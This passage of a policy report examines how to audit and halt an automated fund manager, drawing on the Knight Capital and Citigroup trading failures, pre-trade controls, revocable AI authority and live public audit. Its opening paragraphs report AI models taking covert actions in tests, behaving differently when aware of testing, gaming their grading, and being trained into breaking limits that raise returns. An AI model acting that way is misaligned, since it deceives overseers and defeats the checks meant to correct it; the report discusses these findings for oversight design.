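Deterrence may matter less for software than for people. An automated manager can't gain personally by breaking the mandate, as a human manager can, for example, through a bonus or a bribe. It may follow the mandate simply because its developers trained it to follow instructions. Many people don't need a threat either. In the coin experiment, about 90% of the students stole nothing, whether or not anyone monitored them.

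There is some evidence that the prospect of audit changes the conduct of AI systems. In the trading experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol reported its trades and holdings accurately without the threat of an audit. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about explicit rules against covert action before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' awareness of being tested may account for part of that fall, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

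Good instructions could also prevent many failures that a penalty would not. Under the classification Galeone and colleagues used, most of the research agent's failures called for a change to its instructions. A manager that misreads "no more than 5% in unlisted assets" as a limit on each asset will break the mandate however often the auditor checks, but rewording the instruction would probably prevent the breach.

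The main argument against relying on good training is that the fund's own targets can give software something like a motive. If engineers repeatedly train the manager to earn higher returns, and breaking a limit raises returns, the training will favour breaking it unless it also reliably penalises breaches. An automatic block on forbidden orders is a better safeguard than an audit months later, because a blocked order cannot raise returns, but no such block exists for poor judgement within the limits.

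## Turning a finding into a halt or a reversal

An automatic block stops a forbidden order before it costs the fund anything. A fault that no block catches continues until people act on the auditor's report. Stopping and reversing it takes up to five steps. First, a test detects something unusual. Second, an investigator confirms that it is a real fault. Third, someone with the authority decides to stop the manager. Fourth, staff block further orders. Fifth, the fund may unwind positions by selling what it should not have bought or buying back what it should not have sold.

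Detecting and confirming make up the reporting delay, *D*, while deciding and blocking make up *H*. For the example fund's $100 million-a-day fault, with all times in days,

loss = $100 million × (detect + confirm + decide + block) + cost of unwinding.

Suppose a test raises an alarm within a minute, but the decision has to wait three days for a committee:

| Step | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 minute | $0.07 million |
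| Confirm | 2 hours | $8.3 million |
| Decide | 3 days | $300 million |
| Block further orders | 10 minutes | $0.7 million |

Waiting for the committee accounts for 97% of the fund's $309 million loss. Running the test every second would save less than $70,000, while letting one on-call person decide within an hour would save $296 million. With that person in place, the fund could run its tests once a night and lose only about $63 million on average.

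One minute is also an optimistic detection time for this fault, because the running total of overpayments takes about 1.6 days to raise an alarm. That brings the loss to $469 million, and the decision is still the most expensive step. Under an annual audit, the fund loses $30 billion over an average delay of 10 months, and three more days add only about 1%.

### What the fund can undo

Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes who owns what. Some trades are much easier to undo than others. The costs below are assumptions for the example fund, and most would be higher in a market crash.

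| What the manager did | How the fund can undo it | Time needed | Assumed cost of undoing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued an order | Cancel it | Seconds | Nothing |
| Bought government bonds or shares in large companies | Sell them | Hours or days | $1 million |
| Bought shares in small companies | Sell them gradually | Weeks | $20 million |
| Bought office buildings | Find buyers | Months | $70 million |
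| Committed money to a private fund | Sell the stake at a discount | Months | $150 million |
| Sent a payment to the wrong account | Ask for it back | Unknown | Up to $1 billion |

Reversing a trade does not always recover the loss. If the manager overpays by $69,000 for $200 million of shares in large companies, selling them at the market price does not recover the $69,000 and costs another $200,000. The fund should keep the shares if it still wants them. For this fault, nearly all the benefit of acting on the finding comes from blocking further orders.

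The fund could also give the manager less freedom where a mistake would cost more. It might let the manager trade government bonds without pause but require a five-day hold on every property purchase so that a person can review it. Buying a building takes months anyway, so the wait would do little harm.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly.

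Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

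On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven of the eight servers then worked correctly, but the other ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

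Once trading began, the main problem was the lack of an automatic block rather than slow detection. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account at the open. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the router in less than a second.

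Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions but not the limits on them, and that fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

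Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault. The delay cost about $10 million a minute on average. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's error began with a person typing a number, but automated systems carried out the order. Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, describes the earlier warnings.

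A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares. Because a price feed was down, the field the trader checked used a default price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

Traders could override the order system's "soft" blocks but not its "hard" ones. At 8:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in one window, where only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. The next window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

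| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Orders entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 while checking another screen and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been much larger if the algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. A fund could protect itself in the same way by limiting how much its automated manager may trade in any ten minutes.

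Citigroup's monitoring produced many alerts, but none led to a halt. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. As the market fell, that desk called colleagues and checked newswires to find out why. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

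### What each kind of check could have done

A good annual audit could have found weaknesses in both firms long before the losses. Power Peg had been defective for seven years, and an auditor could have discovered at any time that nobody checked software installations or had instructions for disconnecting the router. Knight reviewed its controls before the failure, but mainly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked, which could not reveal a missing control. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rules, which is weaker than certifying that it complied.

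Citigroup's internal auditors found part of the problem in August 2020, 21 months before the error. They reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks, including those in the system the trader later used, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. Monitoring past overrides might not have stopped this trader, but it could have shown that people were clicking through long lists of warnings. According to the PRA, Citigroup fixed most of the issues its internal auditors and compliance staff had raised between 2018 and 2022, but it was still working on others after the error.

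Continuous auditing would have been most useful at Knight and Citigroup before trading started, because another alarm would have added little once the bad orders were in the market. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, so a nightly comparison of its eight servers could have found the one that didn't match before 1 August. At Citigroup, a comparison of settings could have shown that the New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a group of orders, set at $4 billion by 2022, while the London desk had none.

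The right pre-trade control would have prevented almost all of the damage in both cases, and each firm already had something similar elsewhere. Citigroup had a hard block in New York, and Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when they exceeded their loss limits.

Pre-trade controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup decided to switch off some duplicate checks, and a software bug also disabled a control against repeated orders. That May, its system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped the orders at 2:45, after more than a million. If that rate was steady, the orders must have started about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's own monitoring missed them because the disabled control raised no alerts. A continuous auditor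 could catch this kind of failure by submitting a forbidden order to a test copy of the system every day and checking that the system rejects it.

These blocks are much less useful against the example fund's small overpayments. A $69,000 overpayment on a $200 million trade is 0.035%, far too small to trigger a check designed to catch gross errors. If normal price differences have a standard deviation of $690,000, as in the earlier example, a block set at $69,000 would stop 46% of ordinary trades.

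### Rules that combine fast controls with yearly reviews

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. In the SEC's example, a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions and people take two minutes to notice, it sends $720 million of orders.

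The rule also requires brokers to review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Firms base that certification on periodic tests of the controls, as FINRA's *Market Access Rule* explains. The fast controls limit the damage from an error, and the yearly review is supposed to determine whether the controls and their limits are still suitable. FINRA's 2026 oversight report still found that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

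Brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions for other brokers. An automated manager that trades through a broker therefore can't loosen the broker's limits by rewriting its own code. But those limits protect the broker and the market, not the fund's mandate. If the example fund spread its orders over 20 brokers, it could break its limit on shares in one country without any one broker seeing the total.

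The SEC may soon amend the market access rule. In June 2026 it proposed repealing the order protection rule, which restricts trading at prices worse than the best ones displayed on other exchanges, with comments due by 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) explains that the proposal includes conforming amendments to the market access rule. These would update its references to the order protection rule, so they don't appear to weaken the pre-trade controls or the yearly certificate. The repeal itself could matter more for the example fund, because it would remove one safeguard against overpaying for American shares.

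The European Union's RTS 6 (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have pre-trade controls, real-time alerts and a kill function, which cancels a firm's unfilled orders in an emergency. Firms must also assess their own compliance every year. Britain applies its own version of the standard. A kill function shortens the blocking step to seconds but can't reverse completed trades. In Citigroup's case, it would have cancelled only the unfilled part of the $189 billion.

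The British regulator's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, August 2025) covered ten trading firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many had set them to stop any order that broke a limit from leaving the firm. Their self-assessments were less consistent. Some omitted whole topics, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training, and others relied on outdated policies.

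The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some compliance staff didn't understand the controls well, and that at certain firms nobody had written down who was responsible for them. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the supplier to test them in simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them. A public fund that rents its automated manager could have the same problem. The FCA required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal commitments to improve.

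The review suggests that firms are better at putting blocks in place than at checking the whole system every year. But it covered only ten firms, and the published findings don't include how long any of them would take to stop a faulty algorithm.

The yearly checks at Citigroup had similar gaps. An outside reviewer found that the 2021 review of trading limits had missed an incorrectly recorded threshold, and that the list of controls omitted some controls in the order system. Because the list was incomplete, a yearly certificate based on it would be weak evidence that the firm was safe.

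### Authority that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes automatically reducing an AI agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority no longer applies. The agent's owner sets the maximum authority, and within that limit the agent may do only what current evidence and the owner's policy support.

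The design distinguishes between whether evidence is correct and whether it still applies. Suppose the example fund tested its manager in calm markets and allowed it to trade up to $10 billion a day. If share prices start to swing by 8% a day, the test results are still correct, but they don't cover the conditions the manager now faces. The system could then cut the limit to $1 billion, require a person to approve each trade, or restrict the manager to making recommendations. It could restore the old limit after the manager passes tests in the new conditions.

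When the agent's authority changes, orders approved earlier may still be in a queue. To catch them, the system increases a version number, which Shajari calls an authority epoch, with each change. If an order was approved under epoch 41 and new evidence then cuts the trading limit and starts epoch 42, a final checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the broker, and the agent has to get approval again. Without this check, the fund could reduce the manager's authority at noon and still send orders at 12:05 that the system had approved that morning.

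Shajari tested a version for trading agents in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests checked whether the software denied actions that nobody had explicitly allowed, reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected out-of-date orders. The results show that the mechanism can work in software, but the tests did not cover other kinds of work. Shajari presents the results as evidence about one implementation, not as a guarantee against harmful behaviour.

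The approach depends on the quality of the evidence. If the manager and the auditor share a faulty price feed, the evidence will look fine and the manager will keep its full authority. Shajari also acknowledges that writing a requirement into the system doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. For a fund, the main benefit would be speed, because the owners would decide in advance and the system would apply their decision without waiting for the committee.

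### The cost of stopping for no reason

An automatic halt will sometimes stop a manager that is working properly. Suppose the example manager's trades add 1% a year to the fund's returns, or about $27 million a day, apart from any fault. Halting it saves $100 million a day if the fault is real and costs $27 million a day either way. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, the fund should halt the manager while it investigates when

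$100 million × *p* > $27 million,

or when *p* is above 27%. Most alarms from a single test will probably be well below that. The $27 million may overstate the cost of a short halt, because the fund keeps its existing investments and can make some of the missed trades later.

A narrower halt is worthwhile at a much lower probability. Suppose the alarm concerns one broker that handles a tenth of the manager's trades, and any fault is confined to that broker. Suspending only that broker would still save $100 million a day if the fault is real and cost at most $2.7 million a day, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2.7%.

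A halt can also leave the fund with a portfolio nobody intended. Suppose the manager is moving $50 billion from bonds to shares and is halted after selling all the bonds but buying only half of the shares. The fund is left with $25 billion in cash. If shares rise by 1% before the manager restarts, the fund misses a gain of $250 million, though it would avoid an equal loss if they fell by 1%. The halt procedure should therefore list which orders may still go ahead, such as those that complete a half-finished reallocation or reduce risk.

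Selling in a hurry could cost more than the halt. Suppose a fault has left the fund with $20 billion of unwanted shares, and selling lowers the price it receives by 0.1% for every $1 billion it sells in a day. Selling everything in one day would cost 2%, or $400 million. Spreading the sales evenly over ten days would cost $40 million, but the shares' value could change in the meantime. If the shares have a daily volatility of 1%, the proceeds of the ten-day sale would have a standard deviation of about $365 million.

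A $1 trillion fund can easily accept that uncertainty, which is less than 0.04% of its value. Knight could not wait, because the failure left it short of the capital that regulators require brokers to hold. A large fund should generally stop new orders quickly but take its time over selling, so it makes sense to treat these as separate decisions, perhaps made by different people. Whether the auditor should be one of them depends on how much independence the auditor would lose.

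People may also loosen controls to avoid wrongful halts. Citigroup had a control that suspended orders for a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the error of May 2022. During that error, the control suspended only $2.4 billion of orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Raising the threshold may have been reasonable in March 2020, but the change should have had an expiry date.

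The restart also needs controls. In June 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave it unable to monitor properly when staff used a kill switch and when business resumed. The example fund could restart its manager trading at its normal frequency but at 5% of its normal size. The auditor's price test would still get an observation every minute, so it would still take 1.6 days to detect the old fault. If the overpayments shrank in proportion to the trades, the fund would lose about $8 million in that time instead of $160 million.

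## Keeping the auditor independent while it works alongside decisions

An auditor that can suspend an automated manager could stop a fault within minutes. But whether or not it uses that power, the auditor becomes involved in decisions it must later judge. Accountants call this self-review, and their ethical codes treat it as a threat to independence.

Suppose an auditor designs a test for the example fund that compares the price of each trade with the market price, and chooses how large a gap raises an alarm. The test flags a $200 million purchase of British shares. After a minute's review, the auditor decides that the price is reasonable and lets the trade go ahead. The following spring, the same auditor must give an opinion on whether the fund's controls over prices worked. If the fund overpaid, the auditor would have to criticise their own test, threshold or decision to release the trade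 in order to give an honest opinion.

An honest auditor who releases a trade may still misjudge it in the annual audit, because the reasons that seemed good at the time will probably seem good again. Managers can also excuse the trade by pointing out that the auditor saw it and allowed it.

Blocking trades creates a different problem because nobody learns how a blocked trade would have turned out, so an auditor can always claim to have prevented a loss. The example fund gains about $19,000 from an average trade and loses about $69,000 to a fault, so the 27% threshold for halting the manager also applies to blocking a single trade. An auditor who expects blame for every missed fault and no credit for good trades might block a trade with a 10% chance of a fault. Each such block would avoid $6,900 in losses on average but give up $19,000 in gains. A hundred of them a day would cost the fund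 about $440 million a year.

### Observing, testing or suspending

An auditor who only observes and reports avoids most of these problems. It can criticise any trade, because it approved none of them, and executives can't share the blame with it. This is the best arrangement for a state audit office, whose reports are valuable because the office had no part in the decisions. But the auditor may have to watch a fault cost $100 million a day while others decide what to do. Managers may also start to treat the absence of an alarm as approval, so the fund's rules should state that it isn't.

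Alternatively, management can run the checks and the auditor can test them. The IIA advises internal auditors to do less testing of their own where management's monitoring is thorough. Auditors should first check whether that monitoring is reliable by looking at the anomalies it detected, how managers responded, whether the fixes lasted, and who can change the software. *Providing Continuous Assurance*, by Kocken and Hulstijn, examines a version in which management's monitoring and an external auditor's work on data and controls together provide continuous assurance.

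The main advantage of having management run the checks is that it can block bad orders immediately, while the auditor stays free to report that the checks don't work. The auditor can also get strong evidence from a small test. Suppose it sends 60 faulty orders to a test copy of the system without warning, and management's checks catch all 60. If the checks missed 5% or more of such orders, the chance of catching all 60 would be less than 5%.

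Auditors who design a check and then hand it over to management can find themselves reviewing their own work again. The IIA warns that auditors may impair their independence if they end up owning the monitoring. Even after a complete handover, someone who didn't design the check should test it, which a three-person audit department may struggle to arrange.

The case for letting the auditor suspend trading depends on how management behaves. If the fund has a manager on call who acts within an hour, an auditor who acts within five minutes saves only about $3.8 million more. But executives may not act at all, perhaps because they are hiding the fault or their bonuses depend on the trades. If they ignore a report for 30 days, the fund loses $3 billion. Even a 2% chance of that would justify spending up to $60 million per fault on a way to bypass them.

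State audit offices have long known about this trade-off. The Lima Declaration, which their international association adopted in 1977, says that an audit before the event can prevent damage but creates too much work and blurs responsibility. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) similarly warns that where a government's own accounting, internal controls and internal audit are weak, the state audit office risks being drawn into roles that blur the line between management and oversight.

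A fund could limit the auditor's power to suspend trading. The auditor might stop trading for 24 hours, but only under conditions the board wrote in advance, and it could not approve trades or decide on the restart. A different auditor would give the annual opinion and review the suspensions, along with a sample of the alarms that did not lead to one. This reduces how much the first auditor reviews its own work, though it still makes a decision whenever it lets an alarm pass.

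A large public fund is probably safest if management runs the checks, internal auditors test them and the state audit office observes. The fund could give the emergency power to someone who reports directly to the board and neither invests nor audits. An auditor should have it only if the board can't find such a person or can't trust management to leave that person alone.

### Access to data, code and thresholds

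A fund can cut off an auditor who works from its computers at any time. OECD/IDI list limited access to information among the constraints that affect a significant share of state audit offices. Internal auditors are even more vulnerable to losing access, because continuous auditing needs continual access to live systems and the IIA describes senior management's support as essential. An outside auditor would have more secure access with a legal right to it and direct feeds from the fund's brokers and custodian.

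The auditor should treat a lost connection as an alarm. A feed that fails for two hours a month hides only 0.3% of the manager's decisions. That is harmless if the failures are random, but not if someone at the fund can choose when they happen.

The auditor needs to read the manager's code but should not be able to change it. Advice on code is harder to handle, because an auditor who suggests a repair has helped to design it and will later have to judge whether it worked. The simplest rule is for the auditor to describe the fault and leave the repair to the engineers, though this may frustrate them, especially when the auditor knows the answer.

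Whoever sets the alarm thresholds decides how much error is acceptable. Management can use them to silence alarms it dislikes, while an auditor who sets them alone is choosing the standard it judges against. The board could instead set the largest loss it will tolerate from an undetected fault, and the auditor could work out the thresholds from that figure.

The investment team should not know the exact thresholds. An engineer who knew that the auditor investigated only single overpayments above $2 million could arrange for a friendly broker to overcharge the fund by $1.9 million. But secrecy makes it easier for the auditor to loosen a threshold without anyone noticing. The IIA expects auditors to tighten or relax thresholds over time, so a reviewer should be able to check the effect of each change. If a new threshold cuts alarms from 14 a day to 4, about 900 alarms disappear over 90 days.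 If the fund has kept the data, a reviewer can apply the old threshold to it, list the missing alarms and investigate a sample.

### A log of the auditor's own actions

Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi proposed a more general remedy, a protected log of the auditor's actions that another reviewer can inspect. They worried about auditors cooperating with dishonest managers. Continuous auditing may make this easier, because an auditor who works with the same managers every day has more chances to do them favours. But software already handles most of the auditor's steps, so it can record them at little extra cost.

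For the example fund, the log would record every alarm, who saw it and when, what they decided, and why. It would also record changes to tests and thresholds, lost connections, and requests from management. The auditor could add entries but not edit or delete them.

One way to make changes to the log detectable is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the auditor should send the latest one to an outside body every evening. If anyone later changed that day's entries and recalculated the fingerprints, the result wouldn't match the outside copy, which the auditor can't alter.

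The reviewer could be another audit firm or a foreign state audit office, and would not need to work continuously. An auditor that dismisses 14 alarms a day dismisses about 5,100 a year. If 5% of those dismissals were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one wrong one about 95% of the time. At two hours per dismissal, one person could review the sample in three weeks.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a few corrupt decisions. If only five of the 5,100 dismissals were favours to management, the sample would have about a 6% chance of including any of them. The reviewer should also examine the largest trades, any alarms dismissed within seconds, and any threshold that changed shortly before a loss.

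The log can't capture a phone call in which an executive asks the auditor to drop a finding, or a test that the auditor should have built but didn't. Auditors who know that a reviewer will read their reasons may also escalate everything to protect themselves, which would give the people who have to respond more cases than they can handle. Despite these problems, without a log the reviewer would have to rely largely on the auditor's own account of what it did.

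### Brazil's automated screening of tenders

Several countries have audited public spending while it was under way, a practice known as concurrent audit. Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, which runs the municipal audit lotteries, also created a system called ALICE to screen tenders (public bodies' invitations to companies to bid for contracts). Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022) explain that it collects information every day and sends alerts to auditors and the managers responsible. It combines text mining, data matching and AI, according to Borges, Belga and colleagues in *ALICE*. The trade site Nova Lei Licitação reports that the system examines more than 500 tender notices a day.

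An alert has no effect on a tender until an auditor reads it and contacts the buyer, who can then correct, suspend or cancel the tender. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, also uses a version of Alice and has stronger powers, including ordering a suspension. Between April 2022 and February 2023, the TCU used it to follow 95 technology tenders worth more than R$6 billion in total, and sent 42 electronic messages.

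Public bodies suspended or cancelled more than R$9.7 billion of tenders between 2019 and 2022 because of ALICE alerts, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of innovation in government. That is not the amount saved, because a buyer may correct a cancelled tender and issue it again. Using its own method, the CGU estimates the financial benefit over the same period at more than R$1.3 billion. Nova Lei Licitação repeats the agency's later figures of R$257 million saved and 206 preventive audits since 2024. The audits covered R$25.57 billion of purchases, so the saving is about 1% of their value. Menezes (2022) found that the TCU, the court that runs its own version of ALICE, had prevented about R$291 million of possibly improper spending between 2017 and 2020.

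These figures suggest that ALICE is useful but don't establish how much it saves, because none of them compares the screened tenders with similar ones that auditors didn't screen. Rival bidders would probably have complained about some of the same faults anyway.

An evaluation by CGU staff also judged 76.4% of the alerts unfounded and found that they added to auditors' workload, although it concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs. The remaining 24% is far higher than the under 1% in the earlier base-rate example, but slightly below the 27% at which halting the example fund's manager would be worthwhile. The fund should therefore investigate alerts of this quality before it stops trading.

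*Matriz de Evidências*, a table of evidence from a Brazilian review of ALICE alerts, shows how such an error can happen. ALICE flagged a 2025 tender for requiring companies to be registered, but did not identify when the requirement applied. The reviewers found that the winner would have to show its registration only after the contract was awarded, and that no bidder had been disqualified over the requirement.

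In the same year, one federal audit unit reclassified its work on ALICE alerts from assurance to advice. The IIA defines advisory work as giving advice without providing assurance or taking on management's responsibilities. The new label makes clear that the auditors have not approved a tender just because it raised no alert, but it does less to protect their independence if the same people later audit the contract.

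### Peru, South Africa and Italy

Peru's comptroller began using concurrent control on a large scale in 2017, for reconstruction after severe floods. Auditors visit a project at chosen milestones, such as when a contract is signed or the foundations are completed. They report risks to the head of the body in charge, who is expected to correct them while work continues. The auditors can't order the project to stop, and their reports don't rule out a later audit.

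This is fast enough for construction, where days or weeks usually pass between milestones. Results are harder to judge. The number of problems managers corrected is a better measure of the auditors' activity than of savings, because some of those problems would have come to light anyway. The main objection is that the auditors become joint managers. An auditor who visited in March and raised no concern about the foundations will find it awkward to condemn them in a later report. A 2021 law allows up to 2% of a project's cost to pay for concurrent control, which gives the comptroller a steady income but also a financial interest in more projects going ahead.

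South Africa's Auditor-General examined parts of a R500 billion pandemic relief package in 2020 while the government was still spending it. The office published its first report in early September, a little over four months after the government announced the package. Auditors found overpriced protective equipment and wage-support payments to people who didn't qualify, including some who were dead. The office could not approve or block payments, but since 2019 it has been able to refer serious irregularities for investigation and order remedies if the officials responsible fail to act.

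Four months is quick for a public audit report, but money had already gone to many people who should not have received it. The findings were more useful for correcting later payments, for example by checking applicants against the population register before paying them. The office also publishes preventive control guides, which OECD/IDI cite as examples of good practice. A general guide can reach officials before they spend anything, without involving the auditor in any individual payment.

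Italy's Court of Auditors could examine recovery projects while they were under way and report serious irregularities or unjustified delays to the administration, with possible consequences for the managers. In 2023, after the court had reported delays in several projects, the government removed the national recovery plan, worth more than €190 billion, from this concurrent control. The government argued that the checks duplicated others, while critics, including the court's own magistrates, saw the change as an attack on oversight. The court could still audit the spending afterwards and report to parliament.

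Concurrent control of the plan ended too soon to show whether it made projects faster or cheaper. Its early end does show that live audit can be politically fragile, because the reports embarrass people who can still change the law and who may have left office by the time a finished project is audited. OECD/IDI report that the independence of state audit offices has declined over three successive global surveys, and recommend that governments consider carefully how legal reforms would affect an office's mandate. A fund's founding law could protect its auditor by requiring a large parliamentary majority for any reduction in the auditor's access.

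### From tenders to trades

The Brazilian system works partly because companies usually have a week or more to prepare their bids. An auditor who receives an alert on Monday can read the documents, question the buyer and still prevent a bad contract. The example fund's automated manager makes more than 10,000 decisions in a week, and holding every trade for that long would defeat the purpose of automating it.

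Tender rules are also easier to test than investment mandates. A law may set out which qualifications a buyer can demand, whereas a mandate rarely explains when a share is too expensive. Prices are easier to check for trades, because a listed share has a public market price at the time of the trade and a new hospital has no equivalent. Evidence from procurement therefore supports live checks on prices and limits, but gives little support for live judgements about whether to own shares or bonds.

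Screening decisions before the fund commits to them suits the slow part of a fund's work much better than the fast part. Buying an office building, committing money to a private fund and hiring an outside manager all take weeks or months, involve contracts and are expensive to reverse. The same is true of buying the automated manager itself. An auditor could review that contract before the fund signs it and check, for example, whether it includes a right to inspect the software.

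### What audit offices can do now

State audit offices are starting to build the technical skills for this work. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (2026) draws on consultations with 15 institutions in 14 countries and the European Union. According to Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*, 67% of the institutions had a formal AI strategy, 80% had internal guidelines or policies, and 87% had at least one AI tool in production.

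That last figure, 13 of the 15, is less impressive than it looks, because a tool in production may only translate or summarise documents. The OECD finds that adoption is still at an early stage and that many projects have not moved from pilots to large-scale use. Fragmented data and a shortage of technical staff are among the main obstacles. The institutions it consulted use AI to support auditors, and people still oversee the results. These institutions may also be more advanced than average, since an office with no interest in AI has less to contribute to such a study.

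Newer systems may change this quickly. In *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026) draw on the Swiss Federal Audit Office's use of AI agents to argue that state audit offices can no longer treat AI as distant or experimental. But few offices could immediately take over the live audit of a trillion-dollar fund. They would do better to start with the broker and custodian records, which are the easiest to verify, and hire people who can read the manager's code.

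An audit office that rents its AI should also avoid renting it from the firm that supplies the fund's automated manager. Two copies of the same model may misread a company's accounts in the same way, and the supplier would have a commercial reason to play down faults in either.

### Who should see a live alarm

ALICE sends its alerts to more than 500 users, including auditors, prosecutors, and state and municipal comptrollers, which makes it hard for any one official to suppress an alert. If a fund shared its alerts that widely, however, they would be more likely to leak. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a given alert, the chance that at least one does so is 39% with 500 recipients and 0.5% with five.

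If other traders learned from a leak that the fund was about to sell the $20 billion of unwanted shares in the earlier example, they might sell first. A 2% fall in the price before the fund started selling would cost it $400 million. Publishing a weakness in the fund's controls before anyone fixes it could also help people exploit it.

Because the auditor's staff would know about large trades and faults before the market did, they should be barred from trading anything the fund might buy or sell, and the protected log should record who opened each alarm.

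One possible set of rules for the example fund is:

| Recipient | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The person on call who can halt the manager | The full alarm | At once |
| A board member outside the investment team | The same alarm | At once |
| The state audit office | Confirmed faults and management's response | Within a day |
| A few named members of the legislature, in confidence | Any fault that has run for a week or cost $500 million | At once |
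| The public | The full finding | After the repair and any sales, within 12 months at most |

The board member should receive the alarm at the same time as the person on call. If it went to the operating team first, the team could explain it away before anyone else knew about it. Informing legislators in confidence gives the auditor another recourse if the board does nothing, but only if the legislators have some power to act, such as the right to call the board to an urgent meeting.

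Delaying publication need not reduce accountability if the public eventually gets the whole finding, including when the auditor first reported the problem and how long management took to respond.

The length of the delay should depend on the reason for it. Secrecy to protect the price of the unwanted shares can end once the fund has sold them. A control weakness can stay confidential while engineers repair it, but they need a deadline, or it could stay secret indefinitely. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the same period would be a reasonable starting point here.

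The fund's law should make publication automatic, because a board or government that could postpone it at will could hold back a damaging report until after an election. Anyone who wants more time should have to obtain it from a court or a cross-party committee, and embarrassment should not count as a reason. The number of extensions should be published every year.
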